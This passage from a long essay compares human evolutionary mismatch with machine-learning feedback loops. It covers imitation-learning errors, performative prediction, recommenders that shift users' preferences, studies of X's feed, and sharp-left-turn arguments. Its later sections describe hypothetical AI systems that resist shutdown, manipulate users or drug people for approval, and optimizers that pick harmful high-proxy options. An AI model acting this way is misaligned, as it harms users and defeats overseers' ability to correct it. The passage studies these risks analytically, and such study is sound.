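Laland and Brown rest much of their case on the growth of the human population, a fact they call "overwhelmingly compelling". Human numbers rose sharply after people left the conditions they had evolved in, and the growth came from farming, technology and medicine, which are the parts of human life least like a forager's. They argue that it would be odd if people had started to thrive just when their behaviour stopped suiting their surroundings.

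A population can grow rapidly even as its fit to the environment gets worse. Kopp and Matuszewski distinguish absolute fitness, which is how many offspring individuals leave, from relative fitness, which is how they do compared with others. Whether a population survives depends on absolute fitness, and how it evolves depends on relative fitness. Suppose plentiful food and medicine would let a perfectly adapted population grow by 60% per generation. With the fast lag from the table, it would still grow by 10%. Foragers with no lag might grow by only 1% if food was scarce.

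Laland and Brown acknowledge that population growth measures absolute fitness, but reply that growth rates can be compared and that modern practices clearly outperform those of the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages before farming. That is true of the practices, but it doesn't show that drives fitted to foraging lead people to use farming and medicine well, measured by how many descendants they leave.

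They also predicted that human numbers should dwindle if modern behaviour were largely maladaptive and, citing a 1993 book, said nobody expected such a decline "for the foreseeable future". The UN Population Division now expects the world's population to peak this century, as do Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick. In the UN's central projection, it then slips to 10.2 billion by 2100. A quarter of the world's people already live in a country whose population has peaked, according to IISD, a think tank that reports on sustainable development.

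Laland and Brown also argued that behaviour is largely adaptive in countries that have completed the demographic transition, because their populations are roughly stable, with "marginal growth or decline". But a marginal decline adds up if it continues. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to the year 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, women everywhere eventually have 1.75 children on average. The population peaks around 2080 and is only 2.4% smaller by 2100, but by 2300 it has fallen by another 58%, to about 4.2 billion, roughly the population of the late 1970s.

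This projection is uncertain. KC's other scenarios range from about 1 billion people in 2300 to more than 15 billion, and selection or policy could raise birth rates long before then. Still, poorer countries look less likely than they once did to offset low fertility in richer ones. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, reports that the decline in fertility has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries.

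The evidence now counts against Laland and Brown by the test they chose, but the test was not a good one. Population growth or decline does not prove how large the adaptive lag is, since a plague can also shrink a population. It is more informative to ask whether people leave fewer descendants than they could. In 2006 Laland and Brown could fairly call a break between successful behaviour and reproductive success largely unproven, but six years later the Uppsala study found one in Sweden.

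### Comfort without descendants

The two sides may be describing different things. Laland and Brown have plenty of evidence that people fit their environment to their drives. But the drives are only proxies for fitness, so people could become more and more comfortable even as satisfying those drives did less and less to increase their number of descendants. Cosmides and Tooby would predict roughly this. The cases in earlier sections allow a rough check.

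| What people did | Did they get what they wanted? | Effect on fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Made clothes, fires and shelters | Yes | Raised it |
| Kept dairy animals | Yes | Probably raised it |
| Developed dense, soft food | Yes | Unclear, though it harms health |
| Had small families and spent more on each child | Mostly | Lowered it in Uppsala |
| Cleared forest for yams | Yes, but they also got malaria | Mixed |
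| Crowded into early cities | Often, but they also got infections | Probably lowered it for many |

Small families match the proposal best. Food matches it less well because its effect on fitness is unclear, although Laland and Brown name the taste for salt, fat and sugar as an exception to their own argument.

Clothes and milk don't fit the proposal, because comfort and fitness rose together. Yams and cities don't fit it either, because the infections were side effects that made people miserable as well as killing them. So the proposal covers only some of the harm that people have done to themselves by changing their surroundings.

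Whether a mismatch is pleasant may help predict how long it lasts. People have a strong reason to get rid of an unpleasant mismatch once they know the cause and can afford a remedy, as they did with cholera, but much less reason to get rid of a pleasant one. Obesity falls in between, since many people enjoy the eating but dislike the weight, and now buy drugs that reduce their appetite. Low fertility could last a long time if people are content with it.

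This kind of explanation could explain too much, because one can describe almost anything people do as what they wanted. A fair test needs separate evidence about their wishes. For example, if many people turned out to have fewer children than they had hoped for, small families would partly reflect a frustrated drive rather than a satisfied one.

### What would count as success?

Some writers think the discussion of failure is misguided because humans have done so well. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), measures success by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000, and extinction would score 0. Cannell adds that if intelligence often made species lose interest in reproducing, there should be ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out, and nobody has found any.

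The missing ruins are weak evidence because only one species is known to have developed advanced technology, and its birth rates fell below replacement in many countries only within the last century. Scoring a species zero only if it goes extinct also sets a very low bar, since it could lose 99% of its numbers and still pass. A commenter under Cannell's post suggested measuring total body mass instead, and noted that cattle would then be more successful than people. Cattle are so numerous because people like to eat them, so a high score need not reflect how well an animal's own drives work.

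A more basic objection came from a commenter called TekhneMakre. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the total falls. Suppose that everyone in a population leaves 1.10 offspring on average. A new gene gives its carriers 0.05 more than other people, but as it spreads it also costs everyone, carriers included, up to 0.20. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. By then each person leaves 0.95 offspring and the population is shrinking. (The numbers are invented; the trees in Sotala's example follow the same logic.)

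Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, so genes that ruin their species eventually die out. This sometimes happens, but individuals are born and die far more often than species form and go extinct, and most of the adaptation in human bodies and minds probably comes from competition within the species. If so, the size of the human population is largely a by-product of what selection favoured, and therefore a poor guide to whether human drives still do what they were selected for.

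Katja Grace proposed a broader measure in 2024. Grace argued that natural selection, in the widest sense, favours whatever comes to exist and goes on existing, whether it is a gene, an idea or a rock. Humanity would be doing astonishingly well by that standard, because it has a fair chance of lasting a very long time and perhaps of spreading to other galaxies, despite real risks of destroying itself. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that this is group selection. Natural selection will favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction, as long as their share of the group keeps growing. The Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes the average of a trait, has no term for total existence.

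Gwern is right about the process that shaped human drives. Grace was openly using "natural selection" in an unusually wide sense, and lasting for millions of years would be a success of some kind. But nearly any creature that could plan ahead would want to survive, whatever else it wanted, so survival is weak evidence of whether people's particular drives still fit their surroundings.

Sotala questions whether selection had a target at all. A breeder who likes pale moths might mostly let the paler ones breed. If the parents carry 120 copies of an allele for light colour and 80 of one for dark colour, and the next generation has 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones, the alleles' fitnesses are 45 and 32.5, the number of new copies for each original one. The breeder wanted pale moths, not fitness, and the fitnesses only measure how strongly the breeding favoured pale moths.

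Sotala thinks nature works the same way. When factory soot blackened English towns, birds could easily spot light peppered moths, so selection favoured dark ones. Once the air was cleaner, selection favoured light ones again. On this view, selection also favoured different traits in humans at different times, and people who still have the old desires have not abandoned any goal that evolution gave them.

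A critic in the comments pointed out that the breeder chose a colour, whereas in the wild the favoured colour depended on which moths survived and reproduced. That reason stayed the same when the favoured colour changed, so a biologist could have used it to predict which moths would spread. This seems correct, but Sotala is still right that selection never had to make any animal want fitness.

But an animal can keep its old desires and still fit its environment badly, as the beetles on the beer bottles did. To tell whether a drive still fits, we have to compare its results with what the same animal could have achieved by acting differently in the same place. A male beetle could have flown on and found a female. Most couples in Uppsala could have raised another child and had more descendants as a result, though they might reasonably have preferred not to.

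## How do machine-learning systems change the data they will later face?

The usual theory of machine learning rules out self-made mismatch by assuming that every example a system meets, in training and afterwards, comes independently from one fixed distribution, like balls drawn from an urn and put back each time. Researchers call this the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed. Lewontin's first pair of equations let the environment change through causes of its own, but under this assumption it doesn't change at all. If the assumption holds, a system that rarely errs on a fair test will also rarely err in use.

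A program that sorts photographs of galaxies has little effect on the data it will later face, because galaxies don't respond to their labels. Other systems do affect the data they receive next. Their mistakes can lead them into situations their training never covered, or people may act on their predictions and change the outcomes. Training can also favour systems that change their surroundings in ways that make it easier to score well.

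### Driving off the track

In imitation learning, a system learns a task by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction, in which the system predicts what the expert did from what the expert saw. Suppose the task is steering a car in a racing game, and the expert nearly always stays in the middle of the track. The recordings then contain thousands of views from the middle and hardly any from the edge. A system trained on them steers well until it turns slightly too far. It then sees a view that was rare in training, which makes another mistake more likely. It may soon be on the grass, where it has no examples to follow.

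Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on how much worse than the expert a system can do when it learns by imitation. Let ε be the chance that the system chooses the wrong action at any one step in situations the expert encounters, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the system would make Tε of them on average. Because mistakes can affect later steps, Ross and Bagnell guarantee only that the system's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, if each step costs at most 1. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, Tε is 0.1 but T²ε is 10.

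The extra factor of T comes from the time the system spends lost. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple derivation. Suppose that after its first mistake the system does everything wrong. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, and the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). The expected number of bad steps is the sum, over all steps t from 1 to T, of

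ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1) × (T − t + 1)

With ε at 0.001, this gives:

| Steps (T) | Bad steps if mistakes have no after-effects | Bad steps if one mistake ruins the rest | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

At 100 steps, about 90% of runs contain no mistakes, but in the rest the system loses about half the task on average. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the average number of steps lost across all runs. Testing the system only on the expert's recordings would show 99.9% accuracy in every row.

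Many real mistakes are easier to undo. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems are as bad as the bound, but that the extra loss is at most uTε if an expert who took over after a wrong action would lose no more than u. If getting the car back to the middle takes five bad steps, a run of 100 steps loses at most 0.5 on average. However, ε now has to be the error rate in the situations the system itself reaches, which the expert's recordings may not cover.

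Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train the system on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the system drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in the game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert who can keep answering questions, and according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, the expert's answers don't improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case.

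Later work suggests that the danger depends a good deal on the kind of action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding error as fairly benign where a system picks from separate options, such as the buttons on a game controller. It cites a 2024 result that changing how training penalizes errors may be enough to remove the harm from longer tasks. A robot arm, however, chooses its movements from a continuous range. For some tasks with continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that errors grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure. In one step of the proof, the gap between two runs grows by at least a sixteenth per time step until it reaches a ceiling. Without the ceiling, it would grow more than 400-fold in 100 steps. The action-chunking paper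 proposes gathering more exploratory demonstrations and having the robot commit to several actions at a time.

Nothing in training rewarded the system for driving onto the grass, and its score falls once it gets there. In this respect, compounding error is like the malaria that yam farmers brought on themselves. Developers can notice compounding error fairly easily by letting the system drive and watching what happens.

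### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Its examples include traffic forecasts, which affect the routes people take, and crime forecasts, which affect where the police go.

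They make one change to the standard theory. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers. In place of a single distribution D, there is a distribution D(θ) for each model, made up of the data that would result if people used that model. A model's performative risk is its average loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula because it affects both the predictions and the data used to test them. The second θ makes the data depend on the model, just as the extra *O* in Lewontin's second pair of equations makes the environment depend on the organism.

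In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model is a single number θ, its forecast, and the outcome averages 1 + aθ. As an invented illustration, suppose the model forecasts the number of visitors to a street market, in thousands. Because people like a crowd, each extra thousand in the forecast brings another 500 visitors, so a is 0.5. Before any forecast is published, 1,000 people come on average, so a model fitted to past data predicts 1. After the organizers publish that forecast, 1,500 people come on average. The forecast is too low by a, or 500 visitors, and a longer record of earlier markets would not have reduced this error, because none of those visitors had seen a forecast.

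The organizers might respond by refitting the model to the latest market each time.

| Round | Forecast | Average outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.938 | 0.063 |

The error halves each time, and the forecast approaches 1/(1 − a), which is 2. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. In this example, retraining converges only if a is between −1 and 1. If a were 1.2, the forecasts would be 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on, growing without limit. Their general condition for convergence is that the sensitivity of the data to the model must be less than γ/β, where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function and β is an upper bound on how fast its slope changes. For squared error, γ/β is 1.

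Some forecasts never settle, because each one changes the data used to make the next. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of drivers who avoid a road where a navigation system predicts congestion, so that the congestion disappears. In an extreme case, a jam might form only when the system puts its chance below one half. A company that kept retraining on the latest data would then alternate between predicting a jam with certainty and predicting a clear road, and be wrong every time. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proved that a broad class of continually updated algorithms reaches stability, however the data respond to them. In the traffic example, the stable result must be a mixture of forecasts, because no single forecast is stable.

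### Accurate models that do harm

A stable model predicts well in the conditions it has helped to create, but those conditions may be worse than before. If the bank charges high interest rates because it expects defaults, and the rates cause those defaults, its forecasts will look accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, regardless of how the predictions influence the data, and that such predictions are often undesirable.

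Hospitals run the same risk. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 patients with a certain marker die within a year when given an exhausting treatment, compared with 10 of every 100 without the marker. A model correctly rates the patients with the marker as high-risk, so doctors decide to spare them the treatment, and 60 of every 100 now die. The model separates the two groups even better than before, although its use has led to 20 more deaths per 100 patients with the marker. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out mathematically when this can happen.

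A model can also rely on a pattern that disappears when people act on its predictions. Krueger and colleagues cite a case from 2015 in which a model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because doctors were already treating them more aggressively. A hospital that treated these patients less aggressively because of the prediction would remove the reason for their low risk.

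Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. When the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes, the model seems to overestimate the risk, although its warnings led to effective treatment. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. The schools succeed when those predictions turn out wrong. A hospital or school that judged its models by accuracy alone might keep a harmful one and withdraw a useful one.

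Researchers can test whether predictions affect outcomes by varying the predictions and checking whether the outcomes differ. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) turns this into a formal test and calculates how many cases it needs. The test works in many settings, but it can miss a weak effect if researchers can't vary enough predictions. That may be a serious limit in medicine, where it is hard to justify giving doctors a deliberately altered forecast.

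### When changing the data improves the score

Minimizing performative risk can favor a forecast that makes the data easier to predict, whereas retraining only fits the model to each new batch of data. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is a 75% chance of heads, and heads then comes up 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has the smallest average squared error (0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast). Heads then comes up only 77% of the time, so the forecast is off by almost seven percentage points, but the average error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

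So a system can improve its score by pushing the world towards whatever it predicts best. The gain here is tiny, but it could be large for a company with many customers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with enough influence over people's behaviour can use predictive models to steer it towards more profitable outcomes.

A firm may do this deliberately, but a training method can also do it without anyone intending it. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news service that scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its accuracy by learning more about its current users or by driving away those who are hard to predict. If driving users away would raise the score, Krueger and colleagues say the incentive to do so is present. They call the incentive hidden if the training method keeps the recommender from learning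 to act on it, and revealed if the method lets it learn to.

### Two tests from 2020

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to see which training methods reveal such incentives. In each, a learner can do better later by accepting a worse result now, and it passes if it ignores this opportunity.

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number will not vary in the next round. The learner can therefore guess badly in one round to make the next one easier.

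The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −½ every round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation in this test stands for anything a system might do to its surroundings, such as changing its users, to score better later, so it isn't necessarily good.

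Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. It adjusted the learner only according to its present loss or reward, so the bad guess and the cooperative move counted as mistakes even though they would have brought a benefit later.

Population-based training often failed. This method runs many learners side by side and scores them every few steps. It then overwrites the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as how fast each one learns. Suppose one learner in the game always defects and another always cooperates. The defector earns −½ and the cooperator earns 0, so the method copies the cooperator. Although the method uses the reward from only one round, that reward depends on what each learner did the round before.

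No learner has to plan ahead for this to happen. Something only has to keep copying the winners, as the food companies copy whatever sells. Failures were more common with more frequent scoring and with larger populations, which are more likely to include a habitual cooperator. They occurred even when the method scored the learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues also tried a different outer method, which failed only when it added up rewards over more than one round, so a longer time horizon can reveal the incentive by itself.

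Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, failed without any copying. When a learner happens to cooperate for a while, its cooperation mostly follows earlier cooperation and earns 0, while repeated defection mostly earns −½. The two estimates can therefore stay close together, although defecting is always better in any one round. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

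Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The cooperator then arrives where the defector has just been and earns −1, while the defector arrives where the cooperator has been and earns ½, so the defector is copied and the incentive is hidden again. In Silver and Di Paolo's model of niche construction, organisms that improved their surroundings prospered because their neighbours and relatives benefited, whereas context swapping gives the benefit to competitors. It reduced cooperation nearly to the level of ordinary training, though learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were only ten of them and they were scored after every step.

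### Recommenders that change their users

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who found the articles interesting came back more often. The researchers trained simple recommenders to predict clicks, running 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without.

Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users who stayed shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, the service usually had only one type of user left. At low accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused less change than the others. They caused more only once their accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its task before it benefits from changing its users.

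Context swapping did not work here, probably because changing users required no sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperator gives up ½ now, so it falls behind if another learner gets the later benefit. A recommender that shows people what they are already likely to click scores well immediately, and their interest in the topic also grows. Moving it to another group of users takes away the later benefit but not the immediate score, so the same behavior is still rewarded. Hiding an incentive also can't stop recommendations from changing users, which happened in this simulation whether or not any recommender gained from it.

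Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examined the effect on users more closely in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, users gradually adopted tastes that their feed was likely to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which tried to please users at each moment, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole run.

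Both recommenders shifted users' tastes, but the long-term one shifted them much further and concentrated them around one point. Carroll and colleagues then measured how well the chosen items suited users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-term recommender |
|---|---|---|
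| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 |

By the usual measure, which is engagement under current tastes, the long-term recommender is clearly better. But its users ended up choosing things that were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. This resembles the forager who chose syrup over figs, except that the recommender changed the eater rather than the food. (A recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained with a penalty on such shifts scored 5.28 by current tastes and 6.21 by original ones.)

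Users' original tastes are an imperfect standard, since people often come to like new things for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues did not want a system that kept everyone's preferences fixed, and they used a random feed as a rough guide to how tastes would develop without a recommender's influence.

The comparison also helps separate accidental shifts from those that raise the score. The short-sighted recommender's score did not depend on users' future tastes, so the shift it caused was a side effect. The additional shift caused by the long-term recommender was mostly due to its incentive to change those tastes. Making systems short-sighted, as some researchers have proposed, would therefore probably reduce such shifts but not prevent them entirely.

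Both simulations show what can happen rather than what usually does. The learner in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which manipulation would be rewarded. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders have on people's preferences.

### Measurements on X

Since then, outside researchers have studied the social network X. In a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 715 American users answered a survey about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their algorithmic "For You" feed and their "Following" feed. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026) reports that the algorithm tended to show people posts that conflicted with those values. Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts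 with your values* (2026) reports that the effect was greater for left-leaning users.

The researchers suggest that replies are responsible. People reply less often than they do other things on X, but a reply is a strong reaction, and many replies argue with posts the user dislikes. If the algorithm treats a reply as a sign of interest, it shows the user more posts of the same kind, which provoke more replies. Replies are then a poor proxy for what people want to see, and the algorithm keeps producing the situations that make them a poor proxy. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company changed the algorithm after the results came out and that it now recommends about a tenth as much of this material.

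This study shows what the algorithm selected, but not whether the users changed. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Nature*, researchers assigned volunteers to X's chronological or algorithmic feed and paid them to keep it. *The Political effects of X’s feed algorithms* (LaStoria, 2026) quotes the results. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. The experiment found no significant effect on which party they identified with or on their hostility towards the other side.

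Switching the algorithm off had no comparable opposite effect. While it was on, it had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts afterwards. The list of accounts a person follows is rather like an ecological inheritance, because it keeps affecting what they read after the algorithm that helped build it is switched off.

This is good evidence that a deployed recommender changed both its users' opinions and the accounts they chose to follow. It doesn't show that the change in opinion increased engagement. Engagement did rise, but it might have risen just as much if nobody had changed their mind. To find out, researchers would need something like Carroll and colleagues' comparison, run on real users with two versions of the algorithm that differ only in how far ahead they optimize. Outsiders can't run that experiment without the company's help.

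Experiments on individual users may also miss part of the effect. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what there is to read. Clementson calls ranking by engagement a "selection environment" for messages. If this is right, a volunteer who switches to the chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned to write for the algorithm, so comparing the two feeds would understate the algorithm's effect.

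## Would capable AI systems create the conditions in which their training fails?

X's algorithm can change what people read, but only by choosing among posts that people have written. A system that designs drugs, writes software or runs a company can create options that nobody had before. Several writers suspect that such a system would eventually create conditions in which its training fails, as people changed the conditions that had made sweetness a good guide to food. They distinguish a system's capability (how well it gets things done) from its alignment (how closely its dispositions match what its developers intended).

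Put together from their writings, the argument has four premises:

1. A capable system will open up options that were absent from its training.
2. Its developers checked its dispositions only in situations where the proxy it had learned and the result they intended went together.
3. Nothing in the new conditions brings the proxy and the intention back together.
4. Developers correct the system too slowly to prevent serious harm.

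The premises leave a small gap, since a system could reach a world full of options that satisfy the proxy but not the intention and never choose one. The argument assumes the system will choose one as it searches for better ways to satisfy the proxy.

### From condoms to sucralose

The best-known version of the argument is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Yudkowsky wrote that reality "hits back" at a mind with false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but not at a goal that matches the developers' goal on every case they tested and differs elsewhere.

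In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI system in many video games and simulations. It teaches the system to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas well. The system then becomes skilled in areas far from its training, where it can reshape the world in ways that humans can but chimpanzees can't. Soares calls this a sharp left turn. He expects that the system will still reason well but will no longer be willing to be shut down, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

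Soares's explanation is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, and that these lessons share a simple logical structure. Training therefore keeps leading systems to learn the same skills. What a system uses those skills for is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable leads it to use them for what the developers wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) adds the example of the sweetener sucralose. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains the reasoning. Selection gave people a liking for sugar, not for energy itself, and once they had far more control over their environment, they made something that satisfied the liking without providing energy. Developers also can't directly give a system a wish to help people, so they train it on outward signs, such as whether people approve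 of its answers. A system with more power over its surroundings than it had in training might find that drugging people produces the most approval. Or training might leave it with some odd preference best satisfied by something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

Sucralose is a strange choice as evidence of harm. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that people in rich countries eat enough sweet food to damage their health and fertility. A calorie-free sweetener therefore moves them closer to what evolution favoured. The Dutch children who had sugar-free drinks gained less weight than the others.

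The example works better as a claim about prediction, which is how *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) paraphrases the book: knowing how a mind was shaped reveals little about what it will want in a different environment. Someone watching foragers pick fruit would not have foreseen diet cola. The example also shows how agents repair themselves. People drink diet cola because they want to be slim and still taste something sweet, and any gain in reproductive fitness is incidental. A system that repaired its own dispositions would presumably also do so by its own standards.

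In Byrnes's fable, Ev stands for AI programmers, and the 100,000 years in which humans did as they pleased stand for a period in which AI systems work without detailed supervision. Byrnes deliberately makes the weaker claim that Ev would come back surprised, and thinks Ev would be more surprised after another 100,000 years. He doesn't claim that Ev would be disappointed, because Ev is fictional and the same design would have suited both a designer who cared about DNA itself and one who would accept some future substitute molecule. Either designer would be surprised.

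### What self-generation adds

Engineers have long dealt with ordinary distribution shift by collecting more varied data. The makers of the crash predictor that failed on snow could have recorded some winter driving, because snow already existed. But nobody can collect data on a technology that the system has yet to invent, just as Ev's trial in Africa could not have included ice cream.

DAgger partly gets round this by letting the system drive and asking an expert what to do in the situations it reaches. Mistakes do little harm in a racing game, where at worst the car leaves the track. With a system that acts in the world, developers would have to let it reach dangerous situations to learn from them.

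Searching for the highest-scoring option can make rare failures common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one option in 10,000 is harmful but scores higher on the proxy than any harmless option. Testers who try 1,000 options at random have about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one. A system that picks at random will choose a harmful option once in 10,000 times, but a system that picks the highest-scoring of 50,000 options will choose a harmful one more than 99% of the time. If the harmful options had middling scores instead, the same search would pass over them.

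The shift can also go on without end, since each invention makes others possible. If every round of inventions has a 2% chance of separating the proxy from the intention, the chance of this happening at least once is 64% after 50 rounds and 98% after 200. But if developers learned enough from each round to cut the risk in the next by 10%, the total chance would never exceed about 18%, however many rounds followed.

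### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes thinks a system's ability to start such a shift depends on whether it can generate new variants, select the ones that work, and keep building on them, as evolution and science both do. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without being given new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved in a similar way, using a chess simulator that determined with certainty who had won.

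Selection can rely on fresh evidence or on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent. Evolution has no discernment and needs an enormous number of trials. Mathematicians built their subject largely on discernment, long before any program could check a proof. Most research requires both, because someone has to work out which experiments are worth doing.

Byrnes is describing progress like that of humans, who went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, rather than AI systems that design better AI systems. By January 2025, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had improved because people kept giving them more data and better training. Byrnes judged then that public models did not combine generation, selection and accumulation to any significant degree. A chatbot could tell that an idea was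 wrong but could not permanently drop it, the way an error can be removed from a textbook's next edition. He also wrote that no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, but cautioned that this might already be out of date.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes this as the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, although human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026), notes ten other significant problems that an internal OpenAI model solved, on subjects from quantum games to the difficulty of finding the nearest point in a lattice.

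Byrnes was judging public models, and these were internal ones. But mathematicians also use public models to find and prove new results. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that some systems now come up with a conjecture, find a proof and check it with almost no human help.

This is unusually easy to do in mathematics because a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, while nothing similar can check most plans.

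| | Proving a theorem | Running a company |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Propose proofs | Propose plans |
| Selection | A program checks each step | Someone judges the plan, or tries it and waits |
| Accumulation | A correct proof stays correct | Last year's lesson may no longer apply |

Accumulation is the weakest of the three in released models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) compares these models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. To teach a released model anything new, developers must train it again on the old data as well. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory features are already in wide use, while researchers are still working on systems that change their own weights after release.

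Notes may be more useful to an AI system than the comparison with *Memento* suggests. Much of what humanity has learned in 100,000 years is stored outside people's heads, in books, tools and institutions. An AI system whose weights never changed could still leave proofs, programs and files for later copies to use, which would be a kind of ecological inheritance. Byrnes may be right that a model's context window is a far more limited store than its weights, but the human example shows that a lot of knowledge can accumulate outside the brain.

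So Byrnes's judgement is out of date for mathematics, and in other fields it is probably less true than it was. That supports the premise that capable systems open up new options. But a new theorem seldom gives a system a better way to satisfy a proxy at people's expense. New drugs, software and methods of persuasion might, and selection in those areas is slower and less certain.

### What corrects a skill and what corrects a goal

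A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its axioms, but not that anyone wanted the theorem. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, bases its argument on this kind of difference.

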